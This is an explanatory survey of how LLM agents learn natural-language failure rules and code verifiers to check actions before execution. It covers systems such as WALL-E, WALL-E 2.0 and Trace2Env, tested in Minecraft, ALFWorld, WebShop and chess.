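# Learned natural-language precondition rules for checking an LLM agent's actions before execution

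## Why agents attempt actions that cannot succeed

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An LLM agent uses such a model to choose actions in an environment, such as a game, a website or a simulated house, and receives their results. LLM agents often choose actions that cannot be carried out in their environment. One remedy is learned precondition rules, which an LLM writes from a record of past successes and failures. The rules describe in ordinary language when an action fails and how to check for this. The agent then checks each new action against the rules before executing it.

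The clearest early example is WALL-E, an agent tested in Minecraft, a game in which the player digs up materials and turns them into tools, which give access to better materials. To illustrate the problem, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *WALL-E*, follow the agent as it tries to obtain a diamond. Its plan includes mining iron ore with an unsuitable pickaxe. The system asks an LLM in advance whether the step will work, the LLM wrongly predicts that it will, and the action fails. General knowledge about mining does not settle the matter: pickaxes break rock, but Minecraft sets a minimum grade of pickaxe for each ore. After the failure WALL-E adds a rule that mining fails when the tool does not suit the material, and the revised plan has an iron pickaxe where the first had a stone one. (In the standard game a stone pickaxe is enough for iron ore and only the diamond needs an iron one, so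 the illustration simplifies.)

This failure illustrates most of the key terms. The *state* is the situation at a given moment. For Minecraft, WALL-E records it as a structured list of what the agent carries and wears, its health and food, and local conditions such as light and rain. An *action* is a command with arguments. The "mine" action, for instance, takes an object, a quantity, a tool and a depth to dig to. A *transition* is one step of experience, consisting of the state before the action, the action itself and its outcome. A *trajectory* is the sequence of transitions in one attempt at a task.

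A *precondition* is something that must be true of the state for an action to succeed, such as having a good enough pickaxe in the inventory. A *failure rule* expresses the same fact as a condition under which the action will fail. A typical rule from *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is that making an item fails if there is no table nearby. A rule's *checking method* specifies which features of the state and the action to examine, and how. A *verifier* is a program that carries out the checking method and accepts or rejects the proposed action. It can err by blocking an action that would have worked (a *false rejection*) or by passing one that then fails (a *false acceptance*).

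In WALL-E, an LLM serves as both the policy and the world model. The *policy* maps the agent's situation to its next action, and it is opaque when people cannot tell from it why an action was chosen. The *world model* predicts what an action will do before the agent takes it. WALL-E's world model first predicts whether the action will succeed and then fills in the details of the next state. The iron ore failure required mistakes by both the policy, which proposed the step, and the world model, which approved it. In many environments, neither has access to the full state. WALL-E 2.0 states explicitly that the policy receives only an observation, which may be partial or noisy, so a precondition may concern something the agent cannot currently see.

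### How often it happens

Language models can lose chess games by attempting illegal moves. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2026) reports that illegal moves accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition between language models on Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions. Other models had the same trouble. According to Chess.com's report *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, only one match that day had more games ending in checkmate than in forfeits for illegal moves.

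The 78% figure comes from an older generation of models. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* later put two Gemini 3 models at the top of its chess ranking, with a significant gain over the 2.5 generation, but that ranking measures playing strength, not legality. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tested legality more directly and more recently. Twelve models played 119 Chinese chess endgames, three times each, against a strong engine, and a model lost the game if it made more than three illegal moves in a row. When the models received the current board and a list of legal moves after every step, they lost an average of 2.7% of games for invalid actions or for giving no command. When they had to track the position from the move history, the figure was 27.6%. The two settings also used different prompts, so the missing board may not explain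 the whole gap.

Individual models differ widely from these averages. In the harder setting, the environment rejected 5–9% of the actions from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but 93% of those from Mistral Large 3. Even in the easier setting, where models could try out a line of play on a copy of the board, 32.3% of the accepted trial runs stopped at an illegal move. So for the strongest models, the problem has become small where the environment lists the legal actions, but many environments don't list them.

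These results also point to different causes. The Minecraft agent lacked a rule of the game. A chess model may have learned how a knight moves but have the knight's position wrong. Other failures are unrelated to preconditions. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark of full games, found that 54 of 76 models had games that ended abnormally. Of the per-move errors, 62.1% were replies from which the game program could extract no valid command, and 37.9% were illegal moves. The *invalid action rate*, the share of executed actions that the environment refuses, can therefore combine different faults. A precondition rule supplies the missing game knowledge, and it can also catch a move based on a wrong position if the verifier has access to the true state. It does little for a model that cannot produce a command in the right format.

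### Four remedies

One response is to retrain the model on examples from the environment. Lou and colleagues object that this is neither fast nor cheap for current flagship models, and that it can make the model worse at other tasks, such as following instructions. Developers can instead put past trajectories in the model's prompt. This makes every input longer, which is the main complaint in both WALL-E papers, and the model must work out each time which detail of a past episode decided the outcome. A programmer can also write the checks by hand, but Lou and colleagues note that such checks are brittle and that every new game needs its own. Learning rules is meant to keep the checks short and explicit without a programmer having to write them. However, an LLM may write down a false rule, and the agent usually has to fail before there is anything to learn from, though failure does little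 harm in a game.

### From planning languages to WALL-E

Preconditions are much older than language models. In classical AI planning, a person describes each action by what must be true before it (its preconditions) and what changes after it, and a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A standard notation for these descriptions is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. Planning researchers call the problem of knowing which actions are valid in a given state "action applicability", and a program can solve it mechanically if the descriptions are complete and correct.

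An LLM agent usually isn't given that description, even where one exists. For example, *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) defines the workings of its household-chore text games in PDDL, but the agent sees only sentences about rooms and objects. When an action fails, the reply is "Nothing happens". Shridhar and colleagues observed that an agent that chooses actions without randomness tends to repeat the same failed command, since the reply contains no information it could use to correct it. An agent that learns precondition rules in ALFWorld is reconstructing part of the PDDL definition without seeing it.

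Two Minecraft agents from 2023 took a first step by recording what had worked. *Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) stored the full list of executed actions each time its agent reached a goal. An LLM then condensed several lists into one reference plan, which was added to the prompt when a similar goal came up. Voyager kept a library of executable code for the skills it had acquired. Neither agent stored statements of when an action fails. Ghost in the Minecraft did give the model information about failed actions so that it could revise the current plan, but its long-term memory held successes. Its knowledge of prerequisites, such as the planks and sticks needed for a wooden pickaxe, came from the Minecraft Wiki and recipe lists.

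Two papers from October 2024 used rules. In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) had an LLM review the agent's recent history whenever the agent finished or abandoned a subgoal, infer how the game works, and save the result in a rule library for later planning. WALL-E used narrower rules that describe only when actions fail. Each rule comes with a checking method, and the system keeps the rules that correct the LLM's own wrong predictions. WALL-E 2.0 (April 2025) added other kinds of stored knowledge, and AutoHarness (March 2026) had the LLM write the legality check directly as a program.

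### The test environments

Most of the evidence on learned rules comes from six environments, all of them simulated.

Three environments are about gathering and crafting. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is a research platform built on Minecraft, with thousands of tasks. WALL-E uses its "Tech Tree" tasks, in which the agent starts with nothing and works up a hierarchy of tools, from wood to redstone, and a program determines success from the simulator's state. Mars is a smaller survival game whose designers deliberately changed the rules so that common sense misleads. For example, the tool needed to mine a material is drawn at random and may be a bare hand or any grade of pickaxe. Mars tests more severely than Minecraft whether an agent learns from experience, because an LLM may have read a lot about Minecraft but cannot have read about a world generated for the test. TextCraft,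 introduced in *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023), reduces Minecraft crafting to text. The agent receives a goal, such as a beehive, and must work through nested recipes, crafting each item only once it has collected the ingredients (*ReGAL*, 2024).

ALFWorld has six types of household task, such as cleaning an object and putting it in its place, and the usual test set contains 134 games in rooms not used in training. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products, where an agent must find and buy an item that fits a written request. The agent can search only from the search page; on every other page it can only click. TextArena is a large collection of text games, from chess and Sudoku to blackjack. Lou and colleagues used 145 of them and removed the lists of available moves from some, so the program had to work out which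 moves were legal.

### Feasible, wise and permitted

The learned rules concern whether an action can succeed, not whether it is a good idea or whether anyone has allowed it. Zhou and colleagues say the rules in the first WALL-E paper mainly assess whether an action fits the environment's dynamics, and they name rules for whole plans as future work.

*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) shows the difference between impossible actions and futile ones with a Minecraft agent that has to craft a stone pickaxe. The agent may try to mine stone with its bare hands, which the game does not allow and a precondition rule would block. Once it has a wooden pickaxe, it may wander over the surface without finding any stone because it does not know to dig down. Every step is feasible, so a precondition rule would not block any of them. The baseline agent, which had no memory of earlier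 games and worked from images alone, never succeeded at chained tasks such as mining iron ore. Wang and colleagues trace its failures both to missing game rules and to futile searches, such as looking for wood in a desert, so better preconditions would have prevented only some of them. Their remedy is to have the agent ask a human expert when it is stuck.

In the Chinese chess results, 3,124 of the 4,284 games that models played with the board in view ended with the model checkmated or stalemated. A perfect legality check would have prevented almost none of these losses. Chai and colleagues also found that games opening with the engine's preferred move ended in a win only 13.9% of the time.

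Permission is also separate from feasibility. An "illegal" chess move is infeasible in the sense used above because the game program rejects it, but many actions that people forbid succeed. In WebShop, a request comes with a price limit, and staying within it counts towards the agent's score, but the site will still sell the agent a more expensive product. A record of successes and failures can support a rule against searching from a product page, which fails, but not a rule against the overpriced purchase, which is recorded as a success.

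## Learning rules from successful and failed actions

WALL-E learns its rules between attempts at tasks. In the Minecraft experiments, the agent attempted three training tasks at a time, and after each batch the system updated its rules with two calls to an LLM. In the first call, the LLM proposes new rules from the recorded transitions. In the second, it compares all the rules so far with those transitions and corrects them. The system then translates the rules into code and drops those that fail a test or add nothing. Zhou and colleagues found that the rule set stopped changing after the fourth batch, or twelve tasks.

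### The record

The LLM receives a list of transitions together with the rules it has already written. The transition for a failed attempt at crafting might look like this:

```
state     inventory: 1 log, 2 planks, 4 sticks, 1 crafting table, 60 dirt
          life: 20    food: 20    biome: plains    raining: no    sky light: 0.2
action    craft       object: 1 wooden pickaxe
          materials: 3 planks, 2 sticks    platform: crafting table
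result    success: False
          feedback: not enough planks
          suggestion: make more planks from the log
```

The state is shortened from a sample in Zhou and colleagues; the action and result are invented for illustration. The result contains a success flag (True or False) and feedback, which is the environment's reply. After a failure, it also includes a suggestion for what to do instead.

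Informative feedback makes it much easier for the LLM to learn a rule. If the reply names the missing planks, the LLM only has to generalise from planks to materials. When the reply is just "Nothing happens", as in ALFWorld, the LLM has to find the cause by comparing the failure with other transitions.

The LLM writes candidate rules from the whole record, including failures that the world model predicted correctly. Its input does not include the world model's predictions. WALL-E later keeps only the rules that correct a wrong prediction.

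### The instructions

Zhou and colleagues tell the LLM to write only conditions under which an action fails, which makes each rule easier to state and test. A correct rule about success has to list every precondition, but a failure rule can be correct even if the system knows only one, because a single unmet precondition is enough to make the action fail. However, failure rules never establish that an action will work. An action passes if no rule applies to it, and a precondition that the agent has not yet violated usually goes unchecked.

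The rules must not mention any specific item or tool, because a failure with iron ore should produce a rule that also helps with gold ore. The LLM must also consider only features that influence the outcome, and find as many new rules that fit all the transitions as it can.

The LLM is also instructed to use its own knowledge of the environment, so a rule on the list may not come from the agent's experience. For example, an LLM trained on text about Minecraft can write that crafting requires materials without being given any failed transitions.

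Every rule has the same form: "For action ..., if ..., the action will fail; Checking Method: ...". The LLM must specify which features to check and how. Because each rule covers a single action, knowledge about one action does not carry over to others. The final list for ALFWorld has three separate rules saying that the agent must be holding an object to clean it, heat it or put it down, and none of the three applies when the agent tries to cool something.

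### Revising the rules

Early rules may be wrong because the record is still small. In the second call, the LLM sorts the old and new rules, listing those that fit every transition as verified and those that contradict any transition as conflicting. It rewrites the conflicting rules where it can and puts the new versions in a list of improved rules.

Suppose the agent first fails to mine stone with its bare hands, and the LLM infers the rule "mining fails without a tool." Later the agent digs up dirt by hand, which contradicts the rule. The LLM could then narrow the rule to "mining fails if the tool does not suit the material."

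The LLM does this sorting by reading the rules and the transitions, without running anything, so it can miss a contradiction. The mechanical test comes only after the rules are translated to code.

The published prompt also seems to leave the improved rules out of the final list by mistake, since it defines that list as the verified rules plus the new rules. An LLM that followed this literally would discard every rule it had just improved. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule format for a later agent, and its prompt includes the improved rules in the final list.

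### The six Minecraft rules

Six rules remained for Minecraft after all the steps, including pruning. They cover four of the seven available actions.

| Action | The action fails if | What the check examines |
|---|---|---|
| Craft | the agent specifies the wrong crafting platform, or none when one is needed | whether the platform in the action is the one the object requires |
| Craft | the agent does not have enough materials | whether the inventory contains the materials listed in the action, in those amounts |
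| Mine | the tool does not suit the material | whether the tool in the action suits the object in the action |
| Mine | the agent does not have the tool | whether the tool in the action is in the inventory |
| Gather | there is too little light | whether the sky light level is below 1.0 |
| Fight | the agent does not have the weapon | whether the weapon in the action is in the inventory or among the equipped items |

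The rule numbers show that the LLM proposed at least six crafting rules and at least seven mining rules, and that two of each were kept.

The checking method turns a general statement into a condition that a program can test. Here it defines the vague phrase "too little light" as a sky light level below 1.0. The level in the sample state above is 0.2, so the rule would block any attempt to gather wood or flowers.

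A checking method can also be narrower than its rule. The second crafting rule requires enough materials for the object, but its check only looks for the materials that the agent listed. If the agent has two planks and wrongly believes that a wooden pickaxe takes two, the action passes the check but fails in the game, which is a false acceptance even though the rule as worded is correct.

The checking method adds very little for two of the rules, because the state contains no recipes and no list of which tool mines which ore. "Check whether the tool suits the object" gives no source for the answer, so WALL-E's code has to ask an LLM when it runs the check. The other four checks only compare recorded values.

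Some of the ALFWorld checks also differ in what "yes" means. For putting an object down, the check is whether the item in hand differs from the object, so "yes" means failure. For cleaning, the check is whether the two match, so "yes" means that this precondition holds. Applying a rule correctly therefore requires reading both of its halves together. WALL-E's code for the cleaning rule applies it correctly.

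Earlier systems also learned rules, but as advice for planning. ExpeL (2024), as Wen and colleagues describe it, extracts reusable rules and skills from stored trajectories. In AutoManual (2024), LLM agents build an instruction manual by interacting with the environment. Such advice can cover things that a failure rule cannot, such as a good order for the steps, but the planning model has to recall it and apply it correctly. A rule with a checking method can instead serve as a separate test on each proposed action.

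### What people still supply

People decide what goes into the record. For Minecraft, the state fields come from MineDojo, and Zhou and colleagues adapted the action commands from MineDojo and Ghost in the Minecraft. The craft command has separate arguments for materials and platform, and the mine and fight commands each have one for a tool. Five of the six rules concern one of these arguments. The LLM had to work out how a wrong value leads to failure, but people had already singled out the arguments that matter.

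ALFWorld needs more preparation because the agent sees only text. Zhou and colleagues wrote scripts that convert the text into named fields: the locations the agent can reach, the items seen at each one, the item in its hand and its current position. Wen and colleagues prepared a different set of fields for each of their three environments. In WebShop the basic fields are the page type and the clickable elements. In TextCraft the fields include the goal, the recipes and the inventory. Wen and colleagues fill the fields only with information the agent has already seen, so the rules do not depend on hidden data from the simulator.

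A rule can mention only features in the record. WALL-E 2.0 could learn its rule about a nearby table because the state in its Mars experiments includes a list of nearby objects. The Minecraft state in the first WALL-E paper has no such list, so the corresponding rule checks only whether the action specifies the right platform. That state also omits hostile creatures, a common reason gathering fails at night, and the LLM wrote a rule about light instead.

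The success flag also depends on human choices. Zhou and colleagues do not explain how they labelled failures in ALFWorld, but Wen and colleagues explain their labelling for all three of their environments. In ALFWorld, an action counts as failed if the reply is exactly "Nothing happens." In WebShop, the signal is "Invalid action!", which their own software substitutes for every kind of refused operation. In TextCraft, an action counts as failed if the reply begins with "Could not" or the command is malformed. Feasible but pointless actions count as successes, so the rules cover only feasibility.

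A failure flag alone does not distinguish between an unmet precondition and a badly worded command. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an ALFWorld agent that tried to "put" a tissue box on a coffee table. The game replied "Nothing happens." because that version does not support that wording, and the agent later succeeded with "move". An LLM that received only the state, the action and the failure flag might look for the cause in the room or in the agent's hands and invent a precondition that does not exist.

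The prompt can also contain hints about the rules the LLM is meant to discover. In their WebShop prompt, Wen and colleagues advise the LLM to look for causes of failure such as being on the wrong type of page or clicking on something that is not there. The two WebShop rules their system finally kept require that the current page allow searches and that the target of a click be present. The record may well support both rules, but given these hints, their selection is weak evidence that the LLM could have discovered them without help. The ALFWorld prompt explains what each command does but does not list likely causes of failure.

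### Facts that general rules leave out

Because the rules cannot name specific items, they can omit details the agent needs. "The tool does not suit the material" is true for every ore, but it does not specify which tool iron requires. An LLM can often recall this in Minecraft, but what it remembers can be wrong in the Mars worlds where task dependencies have been altered.

WALL-E 2.0 keeps the general rules and adds two stores of specific facts. The first is a *knowledge graph*, a network in which each link records how one thing depends on another. The links have labels such as "require", "consume" and "enable". If the agent always fails to make item A unless it has *x* units of B and *y* units of C, the system adds two links:

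(B, A, require *x*) and (C, A, require *y*).

Separate labels distinguish a table that only has to be nearby from wood that the agent uses up. The system can then check a general rule about missing materials against the graph, without relying on the agent's idea of the recipe.

The record may not determine the number *x* exactly. If the agent failed with one plank and succeeded with five, and all other requirements were met both times, the true requirement could be two, three, four or five. In general, *x* is greater than the largest amount with which the agent failed for lack of B, and no greater than the smallest amount with which it succeeded. If the true requirement is three, a rule requiring five will block actions that could have worked, and a rule requiring two will allow some that fail.

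The second store is a *scene graph*, which records where things are. After each observation, the system extracts the objects and their positions and adds them to the existing graph. Zhou and colleagues write this as

G(t) = f(o(t)) ∪ G(t−1),

where o(t) is the current observation, f extracts the spatial relations from it, and ∪ combines them with the earlier graph. This lets a check use an item that the agent saw in another room. Taken literally, however, the formula only ever adds information, so a mug that the agent has moved would be listed in both its old and its new place. Wen and colleagues use a similar graph for ALFWorld, and theirs updates an object's position whenever the agent successfully picks it up or puts it down.

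WALL-E 2.0 also changes when learning takes place, updating its rules after every step of an attempt. Each update uses only the most recent transitions and adds the new rules to the old ones. There is no separate call to sort and repair rules, so only the pruning stage removes bad ones. Using only recent transitions keeps the prompt short, but a success that would have exposed a false rule may no longer be among them.

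### Finding the cause of a failure

A failed transition has many possible explanations. In the crafting example, the agent had two planks and was on a plain, and the conditions were dark and dry. Any of these facts could appear in a rule, and the failure alone does not show which one matters.

A rule of the form "if C, the action fails" can be contradicted only by a transition in which C was true and the action succeeded. For example, if the agent later crafts a pickaxe in the dark, that success rules out darkness as a sufficient cause of failure. Further failures never contradict such a rule, so successful actions are as important to learning as failed ones.

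In Wen and colleagues' method, an agent first attempts 50 training tasks in each environment, and the software divides its transitions into successes and failures. An LLM then compares the two groups to find the constraints behind the failures. Its prompt resembles WALL-E's, but the LLM proposes and repairs rules in one call. The prompt gives results only as True or False, so the LLM cannot copy the cause from an error message.

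| Environment | Successful actions | Failed actions | Candidate rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 644 | 159 | 17 |
| WebShop | 190 | 50 | 8 |
| TextCraft | 497 | 219 | 7 |

Comparing successful and failed actions can show which condition matters only if the record includes cases where the possible conditions differ. It may not, because an agent chooses its actions to complete tasks rather than to test explanations, and some features always change together. For example, Minecraft's state has separate values for sky light and sun brightness, but both are 1 in the morning and well below 1 at night. A record made at those times fits a rule about either value equally well, and more data of the same kind would not show which rule is correct. An agent could learn more by deliberately repeating an action with one condition changed, but neither WALL-E nor Wen and colleagues' system collects its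 data this way.

Long and colleagues' system, Trace2Env, handles this uncertainty by recording how well the evidence supports each rule. Unlike WALL-E, it is meant to let an LLM stand in for an environment when the original is unavailable. To do this, it learns from recorded interactions how the environment behaves, which requires rules about what successful actions change as well as rules about failure.

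Each rule in Trace2Env lists its *provenance*, the episodes and steps that support it, and is marked as supported, tentative or conflicted. The LLM that proposes rules is told to treat a repeated correlation as tentative unless a contrast between cases or a constraint that always holds supports a causal reading. For example, a success and a failure that differ in one respect may point to a missing precondition. A rule is conflicted if the same recorded conditions have led to different outcomes, which can happen when the environment is random or the record omits something important. Only supported rules can run as code. In ALFWorld, 17 of 23 candidates qualified, compared with 3 of 12 for a Linux terminal.

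The standard is less strict in the second step, when an LLM reviews the proposed rules. A rule counts as supported if it fits every available transition for its action, its conditions can be evaluated from recorded data, and at least one clear transition illustrates it. Under the instructions, a rule about success does not need any observed failures. By the same standard, a failure rule could be accepted after a single failure if the agent had never succeeded under the same condition. A supported rule may therefore never have been tested against a contrasting case, although its provenance can be used to check how much evidence there was.

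Trace2Env learned its ALFWorld rules from 40 episodes in which the agent completed its task. Long and colleagues excluded failed episodes, but the system still learned that an agent carrying one object cannot pick up another. Successful episodes often contain failed actions, so a system can learn preconditions without failed tasks.

To test the simulation, Long and colleagues had an agent attempt 100 ALFWorld tasks in it, then replayed the agent's actions in the real game. When an LLM simulated the game from an ordinary prompt, the agent appeared to complete 97% of the tasks, but only 3% of the replays succeeded. With Trace2Env, the figures were 88% and 85%. In the tissue box example, the ordinary simulator accepted the "put" command and continued as if the box were on the table. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules, because Trace2Env also stores past examples and tracks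 the current state.

A separate experiment on the Linux terminal suggests that the examples mattered more there. Adding recorded examples to a version that had only definitions of the actions and state fields raised its score by 2.45 points out of 100 (standard error 0.89). Adding rules, notes and descriptions of output formats instead lowered it by 1.12 points (standard error 0.90). When the examples were already there, the same additions raised the score by 0.69 points (standard error 0.63). Neither of the last two effects is clearly different from zero. But the task was to reproduce the terminal's exact output, which requires detail that general rules mostly leave out, whereas a precondition check only has to predict whether an action will fail.

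## Running a check as a prompt or as a program

A learned rule has no effect until something applies it to a proposed action. One way is to put the rule's text in a model's prompt and rely on the model to follow it. The other is to have an LLM turn the checking method into a function, which ordinary software then runs on each proposed action. WALL-E keeps every rule in both forms. Zhou and colleagues describe the two uses with formulas that, slightly simplified, are:

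prompt: prediction = f(s, a, R_text)

program: prediction = ApplyRules(f(s, a), R_code)

Here, s is the state, a is the action, f is the LLM acting as the world model, and R is the set of rules. If the rules are in the prompt, the LLM may misread or ignore them. If the rules run as a program, the LLM first predicts without them, and the code overrides the prediction if a rule contradicts it.

Rules in a prompt work even if the state is described only in words, and the model can interpret vague rules. A rule written as a function needs a state with named fields, but it takes up no room in the prompt, and software can run it over every recorded transition to check whether its verdicts are right.

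### From a sentence to a function

WALL-E uses a translation prompt to have an LLM write a Python function that takes the state and the action and returns a verdict (True or False), an explanation and a suggestion. A function for one type of action must return True for all other types. Wen and colleagues' verifiers return the same three things.

The check for crafting materials is simple enough to follow by hand. In outline, it works like this:

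```
for each material the action lists:
    if the inventory has less of it than the action lists:
        return False, "not enough <material>", "gather more <material>"
return True
```

Suppose the inventory contains 1 log, 2 planks and 4 sticks, and the agent wants to craft a wooden pickaxe from 3 planks and 2 sticks. The function checks the planks first, finds 2 where the action lists 3, and returns False with an explanation that there are not enough planks. It stops there, so an agent also short of sticks would find out only on its next attempt. If the agent first turns its log into four more planks, both comparisons pass and the function returns True.

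The suggestion, which comes from a template the LLM wrote in advance, is to gather more planks, although the agent could make them from the log it already has. For WALL-E 2.0, Zhou and colleagues added example sentences to the translation prompt to make the suggestions more specific. One such sentence names another source for an item.

A result of True means only that the action doesn't violate this rule. But the printed function also returns a message that the pickaxe was successfully crafted, even though the agent hasn't acted yet. WALL-E avoids acting on such messages by treating a failure rule as active only when the rule returns False.

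The function also looks up materials by their exact names. The sample inventory in Zhou and colleagues lists "stick", so if the agent writes "sticks", the lookup finds none and the check wrongly reports a shortage. A model given the same rule in its prompt would be unlikely to make this mistake.

### Checks that call a language model

The materials check always gives the same verdict for the same state and action, but some compiled rules do not, because they query GPT-4 when they run. The translation prompt provides a function, LLM_request, that sends a question to GPT-4 and returns the answer, with instructions to use it wherever a rule depends on knowledge that is not in the state. Two of the six Minecraft rules use it. In the tool check, GPT-4 judges whether the tool is appropriate for mining the object in Minecraft. In the platform check, GPT-4 names the platform the item requires, and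 the code compares the answer with the platform in the action.

These two checks are still prompts with code around them. Their questions are narrower than the one the world model has to answer, which may help because an LLM that overlooks the pickaxe when it predicts a whole action could still answer a direct question about it correctly. But the LLM draws on the same general knowledge in both cases, and its answer can change from one run to the next.

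The surrounding code can also go wrong when the reply is not in the expected format. The tool check rejects an action only if the reply is exactly "False", so a reply of "False." lets the action pass. The platform check tends to err the other way, although nothing in the wording of the two rules calls for this difference. If the reply is "a crafting table" instead of "crafting table", the names do not match and the check blocks a correct action.

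A check that relies on an LLM's general knowledge can be wrong in a world with altered rules. In the Mars experiments, WALL-E 2.0 had two overlapping rules about the materials for making a tool. The code for one rule prompts an LLM for the required materials without mentioning Mars or the possibility of unusual recipes. If the world has a different recipe, this check will block an agent that has the right materials and approve one that has the wrong ones. The code for the other rule looks up the recipe in the learned knowledge graph. When the graph has no entry for a tool, the code finds no required materials and allows the action as long as a table is nearby, so the check becomes stricter as the agent learns.

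Having both rules does not solve the problem, because a failure rule counts only when it rejects an action, so the second rule's approval cannot cancel a mistaken rejection by the first. The published rules may come from a world where this did no harm, since they require a wooden pickaxe to mine stone and a stone pickaxe to mine iron, as in Crafter, the game Mars is based on.

Results in the altered worlds fit this account. When only the task dependencies changed, the first WALL-E's average reward fell from 9.4 to 3.9, while the average for WALL-E 2.0, which uses learned recipes, fell from 9.5 to 6.4. WALL-E 2.0 has other additions too, so the recipes may not explain the whole difference.

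LLM calls can also be wasteful. One Mars rule requires a wooden pickaxe or better for mining stone. For each inventory item other than a wooden pickaxe, the rule's code asks an LLM whether that item is better than one. Zhou and colleagues' example inventory already includes a wooden pickaxe, but the code would still ask about a sapling and a wooden sword. If the inventory had no pickaxe, one wrong answer about the sword would let the agent try to mine stone with it.

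### When the code differs from the rule

Someone who reads a rule may still not know what its program does. The Minecraft rule for fighting concerns a weapon that the agent does not have. The definition of the "fight" action allows the agent to leave the weapon blank and fight with its bare hands, but the printed code wrongly rejects this because no tool is specified. The code for the similar rule about mining tools accepts a blank tool, so the LLM evidently handled blank tools differently when it translated the two rules.

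A mismatch between the text and code of one Mars rule could do more damage. The text says that placing an item fails if the agent lacks the required materials, but the code checks whether the item itself is in the inventory. The two checks are equivalent for a sapling, but under the action definition the agent places tables and furnaces directly, without crafting them first. The check would therefore block an agent that had enough wood to place a table, and without a table the agent could not make any tools. The agent could still place the table eventually, because WALL-E 2.0 carries out its latest proposal once it has used up its revisions, but it would waste those revisions first.

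Code can also turn advice into a prohibition. Another Mars rule is that the agent should not place a table if one is already in view. The reason is that a second table usually wastes wood. The rule is worded "should not be executed", where other rules have "will fail", but the function still returns False with the message that the action failed. In a prompt, a model could treat the same rule as a recommendation and place a second table when the first was out of reach.

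In other cases the translation corrects the rule. When an ALFWorld checking method tests for success instead of failure, as the cleaning rule's does, the printed code still tests for failure. A literal translation of the similar heating rule would block heating at the microwave, the only place where it works. The method for a second heating rule compares the object's name with the whole record of the item in hand, whereas the code compares only the names. The method's comparison could never succeed, because the record also includes the item's condition.

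The LLM therefore translates its interpretation of the rule, which corrects careless wording but also allows the errors in fighting and placing. It often also has to decide how to handle missing information, which the rules rarely cover. The ALFWorld code for using an object looks for it in the recorded contents of the current location. If there is no record, the code treats the location as empty and rejects the action, whereas the Mars code accepts a tool whose recipe is unknown. Wen and colleagues handle missing information more explicitly in TextCraft. Their state has a field that records whether the inventory is known, and the prompt for writing rules includes a warning against assuming exact counts when it is not.

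### Rules in the agent or in the world model

Zhou and colleagues tested five versions of their Minecraft agent on 24 tasks, four at each of six difficulty levels. Replanning rounds are the number of times the agent had to revise its plan for a task.

| Agent | World model | Success rate | Replanning rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | 37% | 35.36 |
| No rules | LLM without rules | 38% | 33.53 |
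| Rules in prompt | None | 61% | 23.13 |
| No rules | LLM with rules | 69% | 15.77 |
| Rules in prompt | LLM with rules | 67% | 16.59 |

The rules made a large difference wherever they were placed. A world model without rules was almost useless, presumably because it had the same errors as the agent and so approved the agent's mistakes. But the 24-point gain from putting rules in the agent's prompt may be partly due to other changes. The figures for the agent with no rules and no world model match, to two decimal places, the figures in the paper's main comparison for DEPS, an earlier Minecraft agent. Unless WALL-E's agent is DEPS with additions, the first and third rows compare two different designs.

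The advantage of putting the rules in the world model rather than the agent's prompt is less certain. Three-quarters of it comes from the four golden-tool and golden-armour tasks, where success was 33% with rules in the prompt and 69% with rules in the world model. On the other five levels, success averaged 66.8% with the prompt and 69.2% with the world model, and the prompt did better on the iron tasks. The two-point difference between the last two rows of the table is too small to show that having the rules in both places is harmful.

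This comparison is also an imperfect test of prompts against programs. The version with rules in the world model had a second component that examined each plan before the agent acted, and the version with rules in the prompt did not. WALL-E's world model can use rules as text or as code, and the label "LLM+rules" on the results doesn't specify which. Zhou and colleagues suggest that rules worked better in the world model because the rules depend heavily on details of the state.

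WALL-E 2.0 repeated the comparison in Mars and found the same ranking. The average reward was 3.6 without rules or a world model, 3.8 with a rule-free world model, 5.5 with learned knowledge in the agent's prompt, 6.7 with it in the world model and 6.3 with it in both. But the prompt result matches the average for the rule-learning method that Tang and colleagues introduced with Mars on both of the paper's measures. If it was copied from that method, the prompt and world-model results may differ because of the rules themselves as well as how they were used.

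Zhou and colleagues argue that rules in a prompt introduce randomness, especially where they conflict with the model's prior knowledge, and that code enforces them. The argument is plausible for checks that only compare recorded values, but it does not hold for the Mars check that queries an LLM for the recipe.

### Fewer invalid actions, but not always more success

Wen and colleagues compared four versions more directly on 50 ALFWorld tasks. All four used GPT-4o and the same guidance about task stages, and differed only in how they applied the feasibility rules.

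| Feasibility rules | Success rate | Tasks completed | Invalid action rate | Average actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 44 | 21.63% | 20.90 |
| In the prompt | 84% | 42 | 12.11% | 18.16 |
| As verifiers | 94% | 47 | 11.00% | 16.18 |
| Both | 92% | 46 | 4.66% | 16.32 |

Putting the rules in the prompt nearly halved the invalid action rate, but the agent completed two fewer tasks than with no rules. Using both prompt rules and verifiers brought the rate below 5%, though the agent completed one fewer task than with verifiers alone.

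Invalid action rate and success rate can diverge partly because an invalid action in ALFWorld uses up only one of the agent's 50 permitted steps, and the agent can then try something else. Avoiding such errors saves steps but does not help an agent that is looking for a mug in the wrong room. On the full set of 134 tasks, an agent with neither feasibility rules nor guidance about stages had a lower invalid action rate than one with only the guidance (16.73% against 26.33%), but also a lower success rate (76.87% against 85.82%).

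Rules in a prompt may also affect actions to which they do not apply. Wen and colleagues suggest that such rules make the agent too cautious, and that a single prompt is poorly suited to both making progress and enforcing strict constraints. *Sentry* (2026) describes a similar effect in a shopping task, where an agent with three learned recovery rules always in its prompt kept comparing alternatives after it had found a matching product. The agent did better when it received the same collection of lessons only after a failure. A verifier's explanation likewise reaches the model only when a proposed action breaks a rule.

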